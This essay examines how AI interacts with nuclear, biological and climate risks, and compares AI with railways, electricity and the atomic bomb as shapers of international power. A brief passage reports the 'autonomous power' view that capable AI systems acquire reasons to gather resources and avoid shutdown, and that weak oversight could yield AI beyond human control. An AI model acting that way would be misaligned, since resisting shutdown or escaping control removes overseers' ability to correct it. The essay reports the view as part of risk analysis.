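# How AI compounds nuclear, biological and climate risks, compared with how earlier technologies changed world order

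## Three kinds of danger and how they can affect one another

A global catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that seriously harms human well-being worldwide. Nuclear war and pandemics are the familiar examples. Climate change is a slower one, and in recent years many researchers have added artificial intelligence (AI). The Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014, works on extreme risks from technology. It wrote a joint letter with the Elders, a group of former heads of government and other public figures, that lists the climate crisis, pandemics, nuclear weapons and ungoverned AI together.

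Governments have mostly dealt with such dangers separately, with different treaties and experts for each. This approach suits AI poorly, because biologists, hackers and military staffs all use AI, and a change in one field can affect the others. Railways, electricity and the atomic bomb each changed the international order, meaning the distribution of power among states and the rules and institutions that govern their dealings. How large the other dangers become depends partly on whether AI does the same and whether states can keep control of it.

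### Nuclear weapons, climate change and AI

Nuclear weapons are made for destruction, and few states have them. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a policy brief by Chaudhry and Klein (2023) for the Future of Life Institute, lists nine: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, China, Russia, Israel, Pakistan, India and North Korea. Only the United States has used them in war, twice in 1945. These states rely mainly on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. Chaudhry and Klein accept that deterrence among a handful of states can be stable, if each side expects enough of its weapons to survive a first strike. They still regard any use, and the nuclear retaliation it would provoke, as a threat to the whole international community.

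Climate change is an unintended by-product of burning coal, oil and gas for energy. Each year's carbon dioxide adds to what earlier years left in the air, and the harm builds over decades through heat, floods and poor harvests. Almost everyone contributes a little to the warming and there is no attacker, so deterrence does not help.

AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon or a by-product. Like electricity, it keeps improving, is used across most of the economy and needs many complementary changes. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), the leading ("frontier") systems of May 2026 could search and summarise large bodies of text, write and debug software, analyse scientific material, generate realistic synthetic media and help users plan operations with many steps. Some, known as agents, use other software to pursue a goal over a series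 of actions. Performance remains uneven, and a model may solve a hard coding problem but fail on a closely related one. Because these systems are improving faster than the methods for testing them, this list is best read as a minimum for late 2026.

Dual-use technologies have both civilian and military or harmful uses. Nuclear technology is one of them, and the European Leadership Network's *From nuclear stability to AI safety* contrasts its contributions to energy and medicine with the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A warhead and a power station are different objects, although the same kind of enrichment plant can supply both. The overlap is closer with AI, because the same model that helps a biologist analyse a dataset might help someone else towards a dangerous experiment, and often only the user's intention differs.

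How much such help matters depends on uplift, the gain in a person's ability to do a harmful task from using AI rather than existing tools. Uplift is different from how much a model knows. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, reports on its *AI & Emerging Technologies* page that AI outperformed 94% of PhD-level virologists in a benchmarking exercise in April 2025. This result does not measure uplift. To measure it, researchers have to give the same task to people with AI and to comparable people with a search engine and textbooks, and see how much better the first group does. The Federation of American Scientists similarly says that a high score on virology questions does not show that a model can help a user carry out harmful biological work.

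### Risk as threat, vulnerability and consequence

*Converging Risks* is the final report of an 18-month project that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) ran with the Future of Life Institute. Scientists who had built the first atomic bombs founded FAS in November 1945. The project's stated purpose was to assess what happens when AI enters existing areas of global risk and to find practical ways to reduce the danger (Federation of American Scientists, *AI x Global Risk Nexus Project*, 2025). When FAS announced the final report on 20 May 2026, it said that AI was advancing faster than the federation had expected and that experts from separate fields urgently needed to meet (Federation of American Scientists, 2026).

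More than 300 people attended the workshops, which produced six memos between June 2025 and March 2026. The memos cover nuclear command and control (the people, sensors and communications through which states learn of a nuclear attack and order one), military uses, biology, artificial general intelligence, cyber operations and nuclear risk. None is about climate change. Their dates matter because AI changes fast. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) appeared in January 2026 but summarises a meeting of June 2025, whereas the Federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) followed its February meeting within weeks. The memos rest mostly on expert judgement, with few new measurements. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, paid for the work, though the final report states that the views are its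 authors' own.

To organise all this the Federation of American Scientists borrows a formula that American security agencies already use:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat covers the actors who might do harm, and their intentions and capabilities. Vulnerability covers the weaknesses in machines, institutions or the people who work with them that let a threat take effect. Consequence is the harm that follows, including harm that spreads from the first event. Reducing one can reduce another. Polio vaccination lowered vulnerability by leaving far fewer people susceptible, and with fewer people to infect, the virus also became less of a threat. The overall risk fell sharply even though the virus never disappeared. In nuclear arms control, hotlines between capitals made the two sides less vulnerable to misreading each other, and treaties such as New START (2010) limited the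 possible consequences by limiting the size of arsenals.

Because the terms multiply, modest changes compound. If AI raised each of the three terms by 20%, an invented figure, risk would rise by about 73% (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 1.73). A large enough cut in any one term can also offset growth in the other two.

The Federation of American Scientists expects AI to affect threat, vulnerability and consequence. Threat may rise because AI lowers the skill an attack requires and extends what capable attackers can do. Vulnerability may rise because AI makes systems more complex, more interdependent and harder to inspect, and because operators come to trust a tool that is usually right. Consequences may worsen because AI can speed up events until people have too little time to check a warning or contain a failure, and because it can spread damage from one field to another.

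How far any of this happens depends on what kind of technology AI turns out to be. The report sorts opinion into three camps:

- The "mirage" camp holds that selective demonstrations and poorly designed tests have made limited systems look general. It points to earlier cycles of AI enthusiasm that ended in disappointment, and it worries mainly about fraud, wasted capital and the use of tools that do not work.
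- The "normal technology" camp compares AI with steam and electricity, whose effects took decades because factories and other institutions had to reorganise around them. On this view people remain the threat, and AI widens the set of people who can do serious harm.
- The "autonomous power" camp expects systems that act for themselves. It argues that almost any ambitious goal gives a capable system reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown, whatever its makers intended.

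If the last camp is right, the formula's terms become harder to separate, because weak human oversight (a vulnerability) could produce an AI system outside human control (a threat). *Converging Risks* works mostly with the "normal technology" and "autonomous power" views. That is reasonable for a study of catastrophes, but it means the analysis begins by assuming that AI's effects will be sizeable, which a "mirage" sceptic disputes.

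The formula also has a mathematical weakness. Multiplying average values gives the right answer only when the terms vary independently, but attackers link them by choosing targets according to their vulnerability. The Federation of American Scientists calls the formula a heuristic for that reason, citing among others a 2008 paper by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox. Suppose an attacker will strike one of two power stations, and an attack would have a 10% chance of success at the first and a 90% chance at the second. The average vulnerability is 50%, but an attacker who can tell the stations apart will choose the second, so the relevant figure is 90%. If the owner then strengthens the second station, the attacker can switch to the first. Anything that makes scouting easier, including AI, makes the averages less reliable. The formula is useful for considering where to intervene, but much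 less useful for calculating the size of a risk.

### Four kinds of link

The formula describes one danger at a time. Dangers can also bear on each other, in at least four ways.

- *Common cause*: one condition raises several risks at once. Rivalry between great powers can push states both to enlarge their nuclear arsenals and to field military AI before they have tested it properly.
- *Causal amplification*: one risk makes another more likely or more damaging. If AI helped a state to find its enemy's mobile missile launchers, Chaudhry and Klein argue, the enemy might fire its missiles rather than risk losing them.
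- *Cascade*: a failure in one system sets off failures in others in sequence. The NotPetya malware of 2017 spread automatically through connected networks and caused disruption far beyond its original target.
- *Mitigation*: a development in one field lowers a risk in another. AI that finds flaws in software can help the operators of a power grid to repair their systems before an attacker gets in.

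Amplification and common cause are easy to confuse, but they call for different remedies. If AI amplifies nuclear risk, keeping AI out of the relevant systems should lower that risk directly. If rivalry drives both AI and nuclear risk, keeping AI out of those systems leaves the rivalry in place, and arsenals keep growing. A common cause also means that bad outcomes tend to occur together, so separate risk estimates cannot be combined as if they were independent.

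The same tool can both amplify and mitigate a danger. A program that finds software flaws can help both attackers and defenders, and its net effect depends on whether defenders can repair the flaws faster than attackers can use them, which may change from year to year.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether good management can prevent cascades. Normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in 1984, holds that some systems will have accidents even when nobody is careless, because their parts interact in ways their designers did not foresee and one failure leads to the next before operators can diagnose the first. High-reliability theory points to apparent counterexamples, such as aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants, which run hazardous systems with few serious accidents. It credits constant vigilance, learning from small errors, and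 a rule that the people closest to a problem can halt the work. The Federation of American Scientists draws on both theories, but its account of AI gives more support to normal accident theory. High-reliability organisations have tight internal control and can see what their equipment is doing, whereas AI systems are often opaque, and many companies and governments deploy them with no common discipline, sometimes in settings where events move too fast for a person to step in.

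### Two meanings of convergence

The usual word for AI's links with other dangers is convergence. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Convergence* page argues that policymakers have traditionally examined technologies in isolation, assuming that they interact little, and that this assumption fails for AI because it combines so readily with other technologies. The page proposes two broad sources of the resulting risks, "convergence by technology" and "convergence by security environment". It defines neither term, but its examples and those of Chaudhry and Klein suggest workable definitions.

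Convergence by technology would mean that AI becomes part of how people do something in another field. The institute's chemical example is of this kind, since AI systems can generate designs for thousands of new toxic compounds, most of them absent from government watch-lists. To turn a design into a weapon, someone would still have to make the compound and deliver it. *Why converging technologies need converging international regulation* (Helbing and Ienca, 2024) describes a wider version, in which AI, gene editing, nanotechnology, neurotechnology and robotics merge.

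In convergence by security environment, AI worsens another danger by changing what governments fear and how quickly they think they must act, without any such technical connection. Chaudhry and Klein note that even imagined advances in AI surveillance could make a state fear for its hidden missiles. They also describe "artificial escalation", in which each side's AI reacts to the moves of the other side's AI. Commanders who assume that the enemy decides at machine speed delegate more decisions to machines, and neither side leaves itself time to talk. Access controls on a model might help prevent the design of toxic compounds, but they would do little about this. Hotlines and agreed limits on military AI look more promising.

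People disagree about how much the idea of convergence should change policy. Helbing and Ienca claim that governing each field separately has already become ineffective. The Federation of American Scientists says only that the older frameworks are under growing strain. That is easier to defend, because a treaty that limits warheads still does so whatever happens in biology. Convergence risks may also be hard to identify. For *Securing converged technologies*, a report on the British government's website, Dwyer and Brough interviewed 16 specialists about which technologies might combine in ways that affect cyber security. The specialists frequently fell back on existing strategy documents and well-known technologies. If specialists find new combinations this hard to identify, any list of convergence risks probably leans towards those already written about.

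## How railways, electricity and other broad technologies shifted power between states

A new civilian technology gives no state power on the day that someone invents it. Several steps lie between an invention and a changed international order, and a country can fall behind at any of them:

1. *Invention.* Someone builds a version that works. Few countries do much of this. According to Milner and Solstad (2021), in *Technological Change and the International System*, the seven largest industrial economies accounted for about 84% of the world's research and development spending in 1995, and most countries get most of their new technology from abroad.
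2. *Diffusion through industry.* Firms buy the technology, rebuild their workplaces around it and train people to use it. Productivity rises, often much later.
3. *Military adoption.* Armed forces buy equipment, recruit people who understand it and change how they fight.
4. *A changed balance.* Some states spread the technology through their factories and armies further than others do. If all of them advanced equally, nobody would gain on anybody.
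5. *Changed rules.* Governments agree on how to handle the technology, or the states that have gained power revise older arrangements. In 1865, for example, European states founded the International Telegraph Union so that messages could cross borders under common rules. It still exists, as the International Telecommunication Union, and now helps to coordinate the use of radio frequencies.

Drezner (2019), in *Technological change and international relations*, calls the relationship between technology and world politics reciprocal, since world politics also affects how fast technology changes. Herrera, in *Technology and International Transformation*, argues from the histories of the railway and the atomic bomb that international politics partly defines what a technology is.

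### Railways, the telegraph and gunpowder

In the Crimean War of 1853–56, Russia fought Britain and France on its own territory, but its rail network was so weak that the British and French could reinforce their armies by sea faster than the Russians could by land, according to Simms and Simms in Engelsberg Ideas' *Rewiring the world*. In 1866 Prussia beat Austria in the second of the three wars that unified Germany, and Simms and Simms attribute much of that victory to Prussia's better railways and weapons.

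Railways mattered because an army's strength in battle depends on how many of its soldiers have arrived. If two states have armies of the same size, the one that gets its men to the frontier in half the time fights the first battles with larger forces. The telegraph helped general staffs direct these movements from a distance, since orders travelled faster than trains.

By 1914 this speed had itself become a danger. General staffs had planned mobilisation around railway schedules, and a government that waited while its neighbour mobilised risked facing a fully assembled army before its own was ready. People later spoke of a "war by timetable". Railways left governments less time to settle the quarrels of 1914, though they did not create them.

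The Crimean War also pushed Sweden into building railways. The Swedish parliament had refused to fund them for more than 25 years, and attempts to raise private capital in 1845 and 1847–48 had failed. Some opponents warned that railways would spread cholera, and large landowners feared the political effects of industrialisation. Milner and Solstad trace the change of policy to the war, which broke out in October 1853, weeks before parliament met. Supporters had long known that trains could carry troops, but the war created a sense of danger, and they now compared railways to fortifications. The state put a naval engineering officer in charge of the main lines, and in the early 1870s it spent almost 15% of its revenue on railways.

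It is harder to say whether railways favoured any one kind of state, because steamships improved over the same decades. The American naval theorist Alfred Thayer Mahan thought sea power was the key to success, while the British geographer Halford Mackinder thought railways had given the advantage to the large land powers of Eurasia. Sea and land powers both made real gains, which partly cancelled out.

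Gunpowder made armoured knights redundant, but Simms and Simms find that it left Europe's existing rivalries in place. England and France went on fighting the Hundred Years' War, now with guns. The Ottomans had the best siege artillery, which sped up an advance that had begun long before. European powers usually copied one another's weapons quickly, as they later copied Britain's Dreadnought battleships, so no one kept an advantage for long. The exception, according to Simms and Simms, was where the other side could not catch up, as in much of the Americas, Africa and Asia. There, superior weapons helped Europeans to build empires.

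They extend this scepticism to the twentieth century, arguing that the United States defeated Japan chiefly because it could build many more ships and aircraft, and only secondarily because they were better. That seems correct but incomplete, because it treats industrial capacity as separate from technology. Electricity is one reason American industry could build so much.

### Electricity and its slow military effects

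In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) examine how general-purpose technologies affect military strength. They start from three defining traits of these technologies: continual improvement, wide use and a need for complementary changes. Improvement continues because a line of research develops around the technology. The need for complementary changes is clearest in factories, which electric motors transformed only after advances in machine tools allowed each machine to have its own motor.

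Computers keep improving, need many complementary advances and have a wide range of uses. Few other technologies have all three traits. Aircraft have the first two, but their engines have a limited range of uses. Nuclear fission had few military uses beyond the atomic bomb, important as the bomb was.

Ding and Dafoe then predict how a general-purpose technology will affect armed forces. It should help them through many applications, most of them undramatic. It should also help indirectly by raising industrial productivity, which lets a country produce more and better equipment. Its largest effects should come late, because armed forces, like factory owners, first have to retrain people and reorganise.

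Electricity gave armies and navies searchlights, electrically fired guns, telephones and radio, but not the superweapons that people at the time expected. One publication of 1889 imagined engines that would deliver shocks on the battlefield, and in 1911 *Technical World* magazine predicted that by 1950 invisible currents would blow up ammunition stores and make guns obsolete. Warships combined many of the devices that were actually built. Dynamos supplied the power, instruments calculated where the enemy was, and electrical communications let officers direct a dreadnought's heavy guns centrally to hit distant targets. In the First World War, British radio intelligence tracked German communications at sea, and many observers considered this the most important factor in defeating the U-boats.

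Electricity also had an indirect effect, through factories. Once each machine had its own motor, owners could standardise the flow of work and expand their plants, which made mass production possible. During the Second World War American industry produced more than 250,000 aircraft, which Ding and Dafoe say was more than Britain and Germany produced combined. Quantity did decide the war, as Simms and Simms say, but if electrification accounts for much of that industrial capacity, technology had a large part in producing the quantity.

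Broad technologies took a long time to come into wide use. Electrical engineers had the dynamo in 1866 and the transformer in 1886, but American industry did not electrify on a large scale until the 1920s. Armed forces were slow too. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board.

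### Why Russia managed submarines but not electrification

Armed forces could not electrify by themselves, because most of the engineers, companies and research money were in the civilian economy. Before the First World War, an electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. The Army had built its coastal defences around direct current, but civilian industry moved to alternating current. Maintaining a separate system became so expensive that the Army adopted the commercial standard.

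If this dependence is general, a state with a weak electrical industry should struggle to electrify its armed forces even when it tries hard. Ding and Dafoe test this by comparing Russia with Britain. Russia tried hard, with its military paying for research and travel, training scientists and subsidising domestic firms. It had some successes. Russian electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, Japan sent a delegation to study at the Russian mine school in 1877, and in 1904 Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat.

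These skills stayed within a few small groups. Russia did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until 1930. It had no leading electrical companies, so it imported essential parts such as high-voltage transformers. When war cut off the imports, its factories could not make replacements. The weakness showed at the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, where the Germans captured 100,000 men. The Russian army lacked signalling equipment and people who could encrypt messages, so the Germans could read its marching orders.

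Ding and Dafoe use submarines to check whether Russia was simply too poor or too badly organised to adopt anything new. Navies took up submarines in the same period, and submarines also changed how states fought, but they were not a general-purpose technology. Russia came much closer to Britain with submarines. It had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war and launched the world's first submarine minelayer in 1912. In the Baltic, British submarines sank 15 merchant ships in all, and Russia's Bars class sank eight in 1916–17.

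| | Electricity | Submarines |
|---|---|---|
| Military uses | Lighting, communications, transport, gun control | Mainly as a weapons platform |
| Effect on civilian productivity | Large | Very small |
| Delay before a large military effect | Several decades | Short, with effects visible before 1914 |
| Skills needed | Electrical skills across the whole economy | A fairly small pool of specialists |
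| Russia compared with Britain | Far behind | Much closer |

The row on skills explains the row on Russia. A navy can train and pay a small corps of submarine engineers, but it cannot create an electrical industry to provide the workers and suppliers that hundreds of separate applications need.

Comparing two countries cannot prove a general theory. Poverty alone might produce a similar pattern, since a poor state can afford one good fleet more easily than improvements in every branch of its forces. The submarines also ran partly on electric motors, so Russia could evidently manage electricity in a contained system. Still, the failure to replace imported parts suggests that the problem was the industrial base, which military money had not been enough to fix.

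### Whether such technologies level power

Ding and Dafoe argue against a common view that general-purpose technologies narrow the gaps between armed forces. On that view, weaker states can soon buy what stronger states have, because private firms develop these technologies, sell them widely and face fairly low fixed costs. For these reasons, Drezner expects general-purpose technologies to level power more than "prestige" technologies do.

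*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) applies this reasoning to AI. Horowitz expects AI to spread quickly among armed forces, and perhaps to narrow the gap between the United States and China, if commercial firms keep leading the field and military algorithms stay close to civilian ones. Early adopters would keep their lead if the most important military uses come out of defence research, which rivals find harder to copy, or if only the richest countries and companies can afford the necessary computing power.

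Horowitz is therefore closer to Ding and Dafoe than the levelling argument alone suggests, and much of the remaining dispute is about what counts as adoption. For Ding and Dafoe, an army that buys a single dynamo has not electrified. Horowitz gives the example of the aircraft carrier, which the Royal Navy invented in 1918 but at first valued mainly for carrying planes to spot targets for battleships. The American and Japanese navies turned it into a mobile airfield. Levelling is plausible if a state only has to buy the technology, but much less so if it also has to reorganise and find thousands of skilled people.

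AI differs from electricity in ways that support both sides of this argument. The Federation of American Scientists points out that anyone who obtains a model's weights, the learned numbers that encode its capabilities, can copy or modify it. Copying a model costs much less than building a second power station. But training and running the most capable models requires advanced chips in large data centres, so a state that imports its chips could end up in the same position as Russia with its imported transformers. Useful AI will probably reach many armed forces, while the largest gains go to states with their own computing power and a broad supply of engineers.

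### The newest industry or the widest use

A similar dispute concerns economic leadership. In his Oxford doctoral thesis, Ding (2021) describes the standard explanation of how technology makes some powers rise and others fall, in which a country dominates innovation in the newest, fastest-growing industries (the "leading sectors") and takes monopoly profits from them. He argues that it matters more how widely a country spreads a general-purpose technology through its whole economy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, a review of the book that followed, likens the contest to a marathon that patient and adaptive countries win.

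Someone who believes in leading sectors will ask which country has the pioneering firms and the largest share of a new market. Ding's theory instead implies counting the ordinary firms that use the technology and the engineers who can adapt it to those firms' needs.

Japan is a good case for comparing them. In the 1980s, American policymakers feared that Japan would become the leading economic power through its dominance in consumer electronics and semiconductors (Wellisz 2024, *Tomorrow's Electricity*), but it did not. Ding and Dafoe calculate that in 2000–05, decades after the first personal computers, the United States had nearly twice as many computers per person as Japan. That fits Ding's theory well, although Japan's collapsed property bubble and ageing population also held back its growth.

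In an interview with ECIPE (2025), a think tank in Brussels, Ding said that his book does not fully explain why Britain became a great power. It examines how new technology could have made Britain the leader in productivity, assuming that technology drove its rise. A lead in productivity is only one source of international power, so the theory does not predict who will win a war or set the rules afterwards.

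The theory implies that having the best AI model matters less than most commentary assumes. Ding and Dafoe expect armed forces to gain more from links to a wide base of AI engineers than from a few star researchers, because someone has to adapt general models to each task.

### Rivalry as an accelerator

How fast a technology spreads also depends partly on how threatened governments feel. Milner and Solstad propose a general theory of this, and the Swedish railways are an example. Most governments face domestic groups that would lose from a new technology and lobby against it. When foreign rivals look dangerous, falling behind becomes riskier, and governments are more willing to overrule these groups.

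Their mathematical model has a government, firms that dislike the new technology and consumers who like it. Both groups offer the government support in return for policies that suit them. The government chooses how strongly to promote the technology, *s*, between 0 and 1, and in equilibrium it picks the value that maximises

3V(s; τ) + g_f(s) + g_c(s)

V is the expected payoff from a possible dispute with another state, and it rises with *s* because technology makes a country stronger. It appears three times because the government, the firms and the consumers all want the country to come through a dispute safely. The firms' own benefit from adoption, g_f, falls as *s* rises, while the consumers' benefit, g_c, grows. The competitiveness of the international system, τ, equals p/γ, the probability of a dispute divided by the spread of strength among states.

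The spread of power among states matters because a little extra strength helps most against an opponent of about the same strength. A small country that modernises will change the outcome of very few disputes if a few large states hold most of the power, but it will change more if states are closely matched. When τ is higher, the government therefore promotes the technology more, and the firms have less reason to resist.

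To test the theory, Milner and Solstad followed twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries between 1820 and 2008. They measured the concentration of power from states' shares of population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, iron and steel output and energy use. When concentration fell by one standard deviation from its average, the expected growth in a technology's use per person rose from 4.26% to 5.6% a year, enough to double use in about twelve and a half years instead of a little over 16.

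That effect is large on average, but it predicts individual cases poorly. The main statistical model explains only about 9% of the variation across countries, technologies and years. To investigate cause, Milner and Solstad ran Granger tests, which check whether one series' past values improve predictions of another series beyond what that other series' own past values can predict. Changes in the concentration of power helped to predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse. They acknowledge that this order in time does not prove cause. There is also only one international system, and it has had few large shifts, so two centuries of data contain fewer independent tests than the number of observations suggests.

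Two further checks support the theory. Steel and energy use are signs of technology adoption, so Milner and Solstad recalculated concentration without them, and the result held. When they dropped televisions and cash machines, which do little for national defence, the relationship grew about 20% stronger, as one would expect if fear of rivals drives adoption.

Rivalry gives a state a reason to adopt a technology but not the ability to do so. Russia before 1914 had dangerous rivals and a military that wanted electricity, but lacked the engineers and suppliers. Competition between the United States and China should therefore speed up AI adoption most in countries that already have strong computing industries.

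### Where AI fits

The Federation of American Scientists' report describes three camps: "mirage", "normal technology" and "autonomous power". Each draws on a different history, which implies a different future for the balance of power.

People in the "mirage" camp compare AI to cryptocurrencies and to earlier waves of enthusiasm about AI. If they are right, some AI tools will still be useful, but productivity will not rise enough to shift power between states. The countries that invest most might even weaken themselves by putting capital into data centres that never earn it back.

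The "normal technology" camp relies on steam and electricity as precedents. Narayanan and Kapoor, who named the view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word does not mean unimportant. They present their thesis as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation that people treat AI as a tool they can keep under control. A reader can accept the description and still doubt the prediction.

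Ding and Dafoe give this camp a rough timetable. The current wave of AI began with breakthroughs in deep learning in the early 2010s. If AI takes as long as electricity did, its gestation period could last until around the 2050s, whereas influential articles on AI and security had expected large military effects within ten to twenty years. Ding and Dafoe also expect AI to matter more in communications, intelligence, logistics and decision support than in autonomous weapons. Their timetable rests on a single precedent, so it is more useful as a warning against confident short forecasts than as a forecast.

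The "autonomous power" camp rejects the comparison between AI and electricity. Its members instead compare AI to biological evolution, unfamiliar forms of intelligence and pandemics, and think very steep changes could come within years. For them, whether any state stays in control matters as well as which state benefits.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 does not clearly favour either fast or slow change, partly because the two sides measure different things. Those who expect fast change point to rapid gains on tests of AI capability, especially in software engineering, while those who expect slow change point to problems with reliability. The Federation of American Scientists reported in May 2026 that AI agents could do well on a benchmark and still behave unpredictably from one run to the next, and that rising accuracy could hide much smaller gains in consistency and safety. It found that organisations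 were nevertheless building AI into more high-stakes work. If that continues, AI could spread quickly without working well, an outcome that neither side emphasises.

Capability tests are a poor measure of how widely AI has spread. Economic historians measured American electrification by electricity's share of factory horsepower. Ding and Dafoe tracked when armed forces first acquired an electrical device, when they first used it in war and when it became standard equipment. The same distinctions would help in tracking military use of AI. An army that has signed a contract for an AI model, or tried one in an exercise, is only at the start of that sequence.

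In *The Path of Most Resistance* (2025), Dumbacher, a nuclear security specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, expects even artificial general intelligence (often defined as AI that matches people at cognitive tasks) to follow the pattern of earlier information technologies. She argues that it would have no military effect until someone integrated it with hardware or infrastructure such as aircraft, pipelines or water plants. Her argument is strongest for conventional forces, where equipment lasts for decades, and weaker for cyberattacks, because much of the infrastructure an attacker needs is already online.

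Automated research is the main reason to think that AI could spread faster than earlier broad technologies did. AI systems are becoming better at programming, which is a large part of AI research. Companies can use them to develop better systems, which can then do more of the research. If each round made the next one faster, progress could accelerate sharply, which researchers call an "intelligence explosion". Electricity had no equivalent, because generators could not design better generators.

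However, this loop speeds up invention, whereas electricity's long delays came mostly from diffusion. The US Navy's 15 years with radio included a fight over authority, which a better radio would not have ended. For automated research to shorten diffusion as well, AI would have to do much of the adapting itself, for example by rewriting an organisation's old software or running its tasks without new staff. It might also replace the organisation's workers so fully that few remained to retrain. Garfinkel (2023) similarly thinks, in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, that general-purpose technologies usually transform societies gradually, but that the closest precedents would be the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions if AI came to replace human labour in most fields.

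Automated research therefore weakens the historical case for slow change without overturning it. The parts of the economy that are mostly software could change within years. Factories, power grids and armies will probably take longer, because people have to build equipment, test it and agree on who is in charge. Governments in an intense rivalry could shorten even those delays by skipping some of the testing.

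Slow diffusion would still leave the world exposed to some dangers. Russia could not electrify its army, but a fairly small group of specialists gave it effective submarines. Likewise, a state that is slow to use AI across its economy could still put it into a single critical system, and a small group could use it for a single attack. Neither would need the decades of reorganisation that a shift in national power seems to require.

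## What nuclear weapons changed in world politics

The atomic bomb changed the balance of power quickly and through a single application, whereas railways and electricity had changed it slowly through many. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus in December 1938, and less than seven years later the United States used fission to destroy two cities. Herrera's claim that international politics partly defines a technology fits this case well. Scientists who had fled Europe feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and the American government responded with the Manhattan Project, a secret programme that cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people.

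On the night of 9–10 March 1945, about 280 American bombers dropped some 1,700 tons of incendiary bombs on Tokyo and killed perhaps 100,000 people. On 6 August, one aircraft dropped one bomb on Hiroshima. The bomb exploded with the force of roughly 15,000 tons of TNT and killed a comparable number of people. Air forces could already destroy a city before Hiroshima, but they needed hundreds of aircraft to do it. Each bomber over Tokyo carried about six tons, so matching the Hiroshima bomb's explosive force ton for ton would have taken about 2,500 bomber loads.

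Hydrogen bombs, which the United States first tested in 1952, widened the gap again. The largest test, by the Soviet Union in 1961, released energy equal to about 50 million tons of TNT, more than 3,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Even North Korea, the newest nuclear power, has tested a device of more than 150,000 tons, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025).

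Nuclear weapons made previously effective air defences inadequate. Defenders who shot down a tenth of the bombers in every raid could wear out a conventional air force within weeks. In a nuclear attack, the same success rate would let through nine bombers in ten, each able to wreck a city.

### Deterrence and the second strike

A government that cannot stop every warhead can still deter an attack. Its rival has to believe that enough weapons would survive a surprise attack to do unacceptable damage, and that someone would fire them. Strategists call the ability to absorb a first strike and still retaliate a second-strike capability. When both sides have it, neither can win a nuclear war, because whoever strikes first loses its own cities to retaliation.

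Owning a few bombs does not guarantee this. In an example with invented numbers, a state has ten missiles at known sites, and an enemy aims two warheads at each. If each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying its target, each missile has a 4% chance of surviving (0.2 × 0.2). The enemy then has about a 66% chance of destroying all ten (0.96 to the tenth power). If the state has a hundred missiles, attacked the same way, that chance drops below 2%, and on average four survive.

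If better guidance raises each warhead's chance of success to 90%, the enemy's chance of destroying every missile rises to about 90% against ten missiles and 37% against a hundred. These figures hold only if each warhead succeeds or fails independently and the attacker knows where every missile is. Submarines and mobile launchers are expensive, but they keep the attacker from knowing this.

A vulnerable nuclear arsenal invites attack because the enemy has a chance to destroy it and remove the threat. The owner knows this and may decide to fire before losing the missiles, or to let junior officers launch on their own authority. The enemy can foresee that, which gives it more reason to strike first. In peacetime, the chance that a single missile would survive is probably enough to deter anyone. Once a war has started and a nuclear exchange looks likely anyway, an attack with a 66% chance of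 disarming the other side may look like the least bad option.

Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear-armed state has reason to strike first or to fear that it will have to. It depends more on whether weapons can survive a first strike than on how few there are, so deep cuts can sometimes undermine it.

It is harder to explain why anyone would carry out the threat. Few people would believe that Washington would destroy Moscow over a border skirmish if Moscow could destroy Washington in return. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that leaders are cautious about starting a war because it might escalate against everyone's wishes, for instance through a false alarm or an officer acting alone. This risk can deter them without anyone threatening a deliberately suicidal attack.

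On this account, leaders' lack of full control over their own forces helps deter smaller wars. With perfect control, each side could fight a conventional war under the protection of its nuclear weapons, confident that no one would escalate. Scholars call this the stability–instability paradox, and it has also worried practitioners such as Deng Xiaoping, who warned that conventional war remained possible because perhaps no one would dare to use nuclear weapons.

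### The theory of the nuclear revolution

The American political scientist Robert Jervis built a general theory on this reasoning, most fully in his 1989 book *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution*. *Book Review Roundtable* revisits the book thirty years later. In it, Gavin credits Jervis with doing more than any other scholar to explain what nuclear weapons do in American statecraft, but still finds the question hard to answer.

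The theory starts from a mutual second-strike capability, which makes military victory impossible. Air University's *The Nuclear Revolution* lists what Jervis thought would follow. Peace among the major powers becomes more likely, and the status quo tends to last because upsetting it might lead to nuclear war. Crises are infrequent and concern places of secondary importance to the great powers. Even a slight chance of nuclear war is enough to make a threat work.

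The prediction about crises rests partly on psychology. d'Ambruoso (2021) explains in *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution* that people usually mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. A state defending what it has should therefore run greater risks than a state trying to take it, and a challenger who understands this will not start a crisis. The theory also implies that arms racing is futile. Before nuclear weapons, a larger army improved a state's chances of winning, but once both sides can retaliate, a small nuclear force deters as well as a large one.

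### How the predictions have fared

The prediction that great powers would stay at peace has proved the most accurate. Jervis, in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, called the peace since 1945 unprecedented, and it has now lasted 81 years. Green's tally in *The Revolution that Failed*, made before 2025, includes no nuclear wars since Nagasaki and only two conventional wars between nuclear-armed states.

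It is less certain that the bomb caused this peace, partly because there is no Cold War without nuclear weapons for comparison. Another explanation is that peace would have lasted anyway because people remembered the Second World War and generally feared escalation, and both superpowers were fairly content with what they had. Statistical studies that account for other causes of war give mixed results on whether nuclear-armed states fight each other less.

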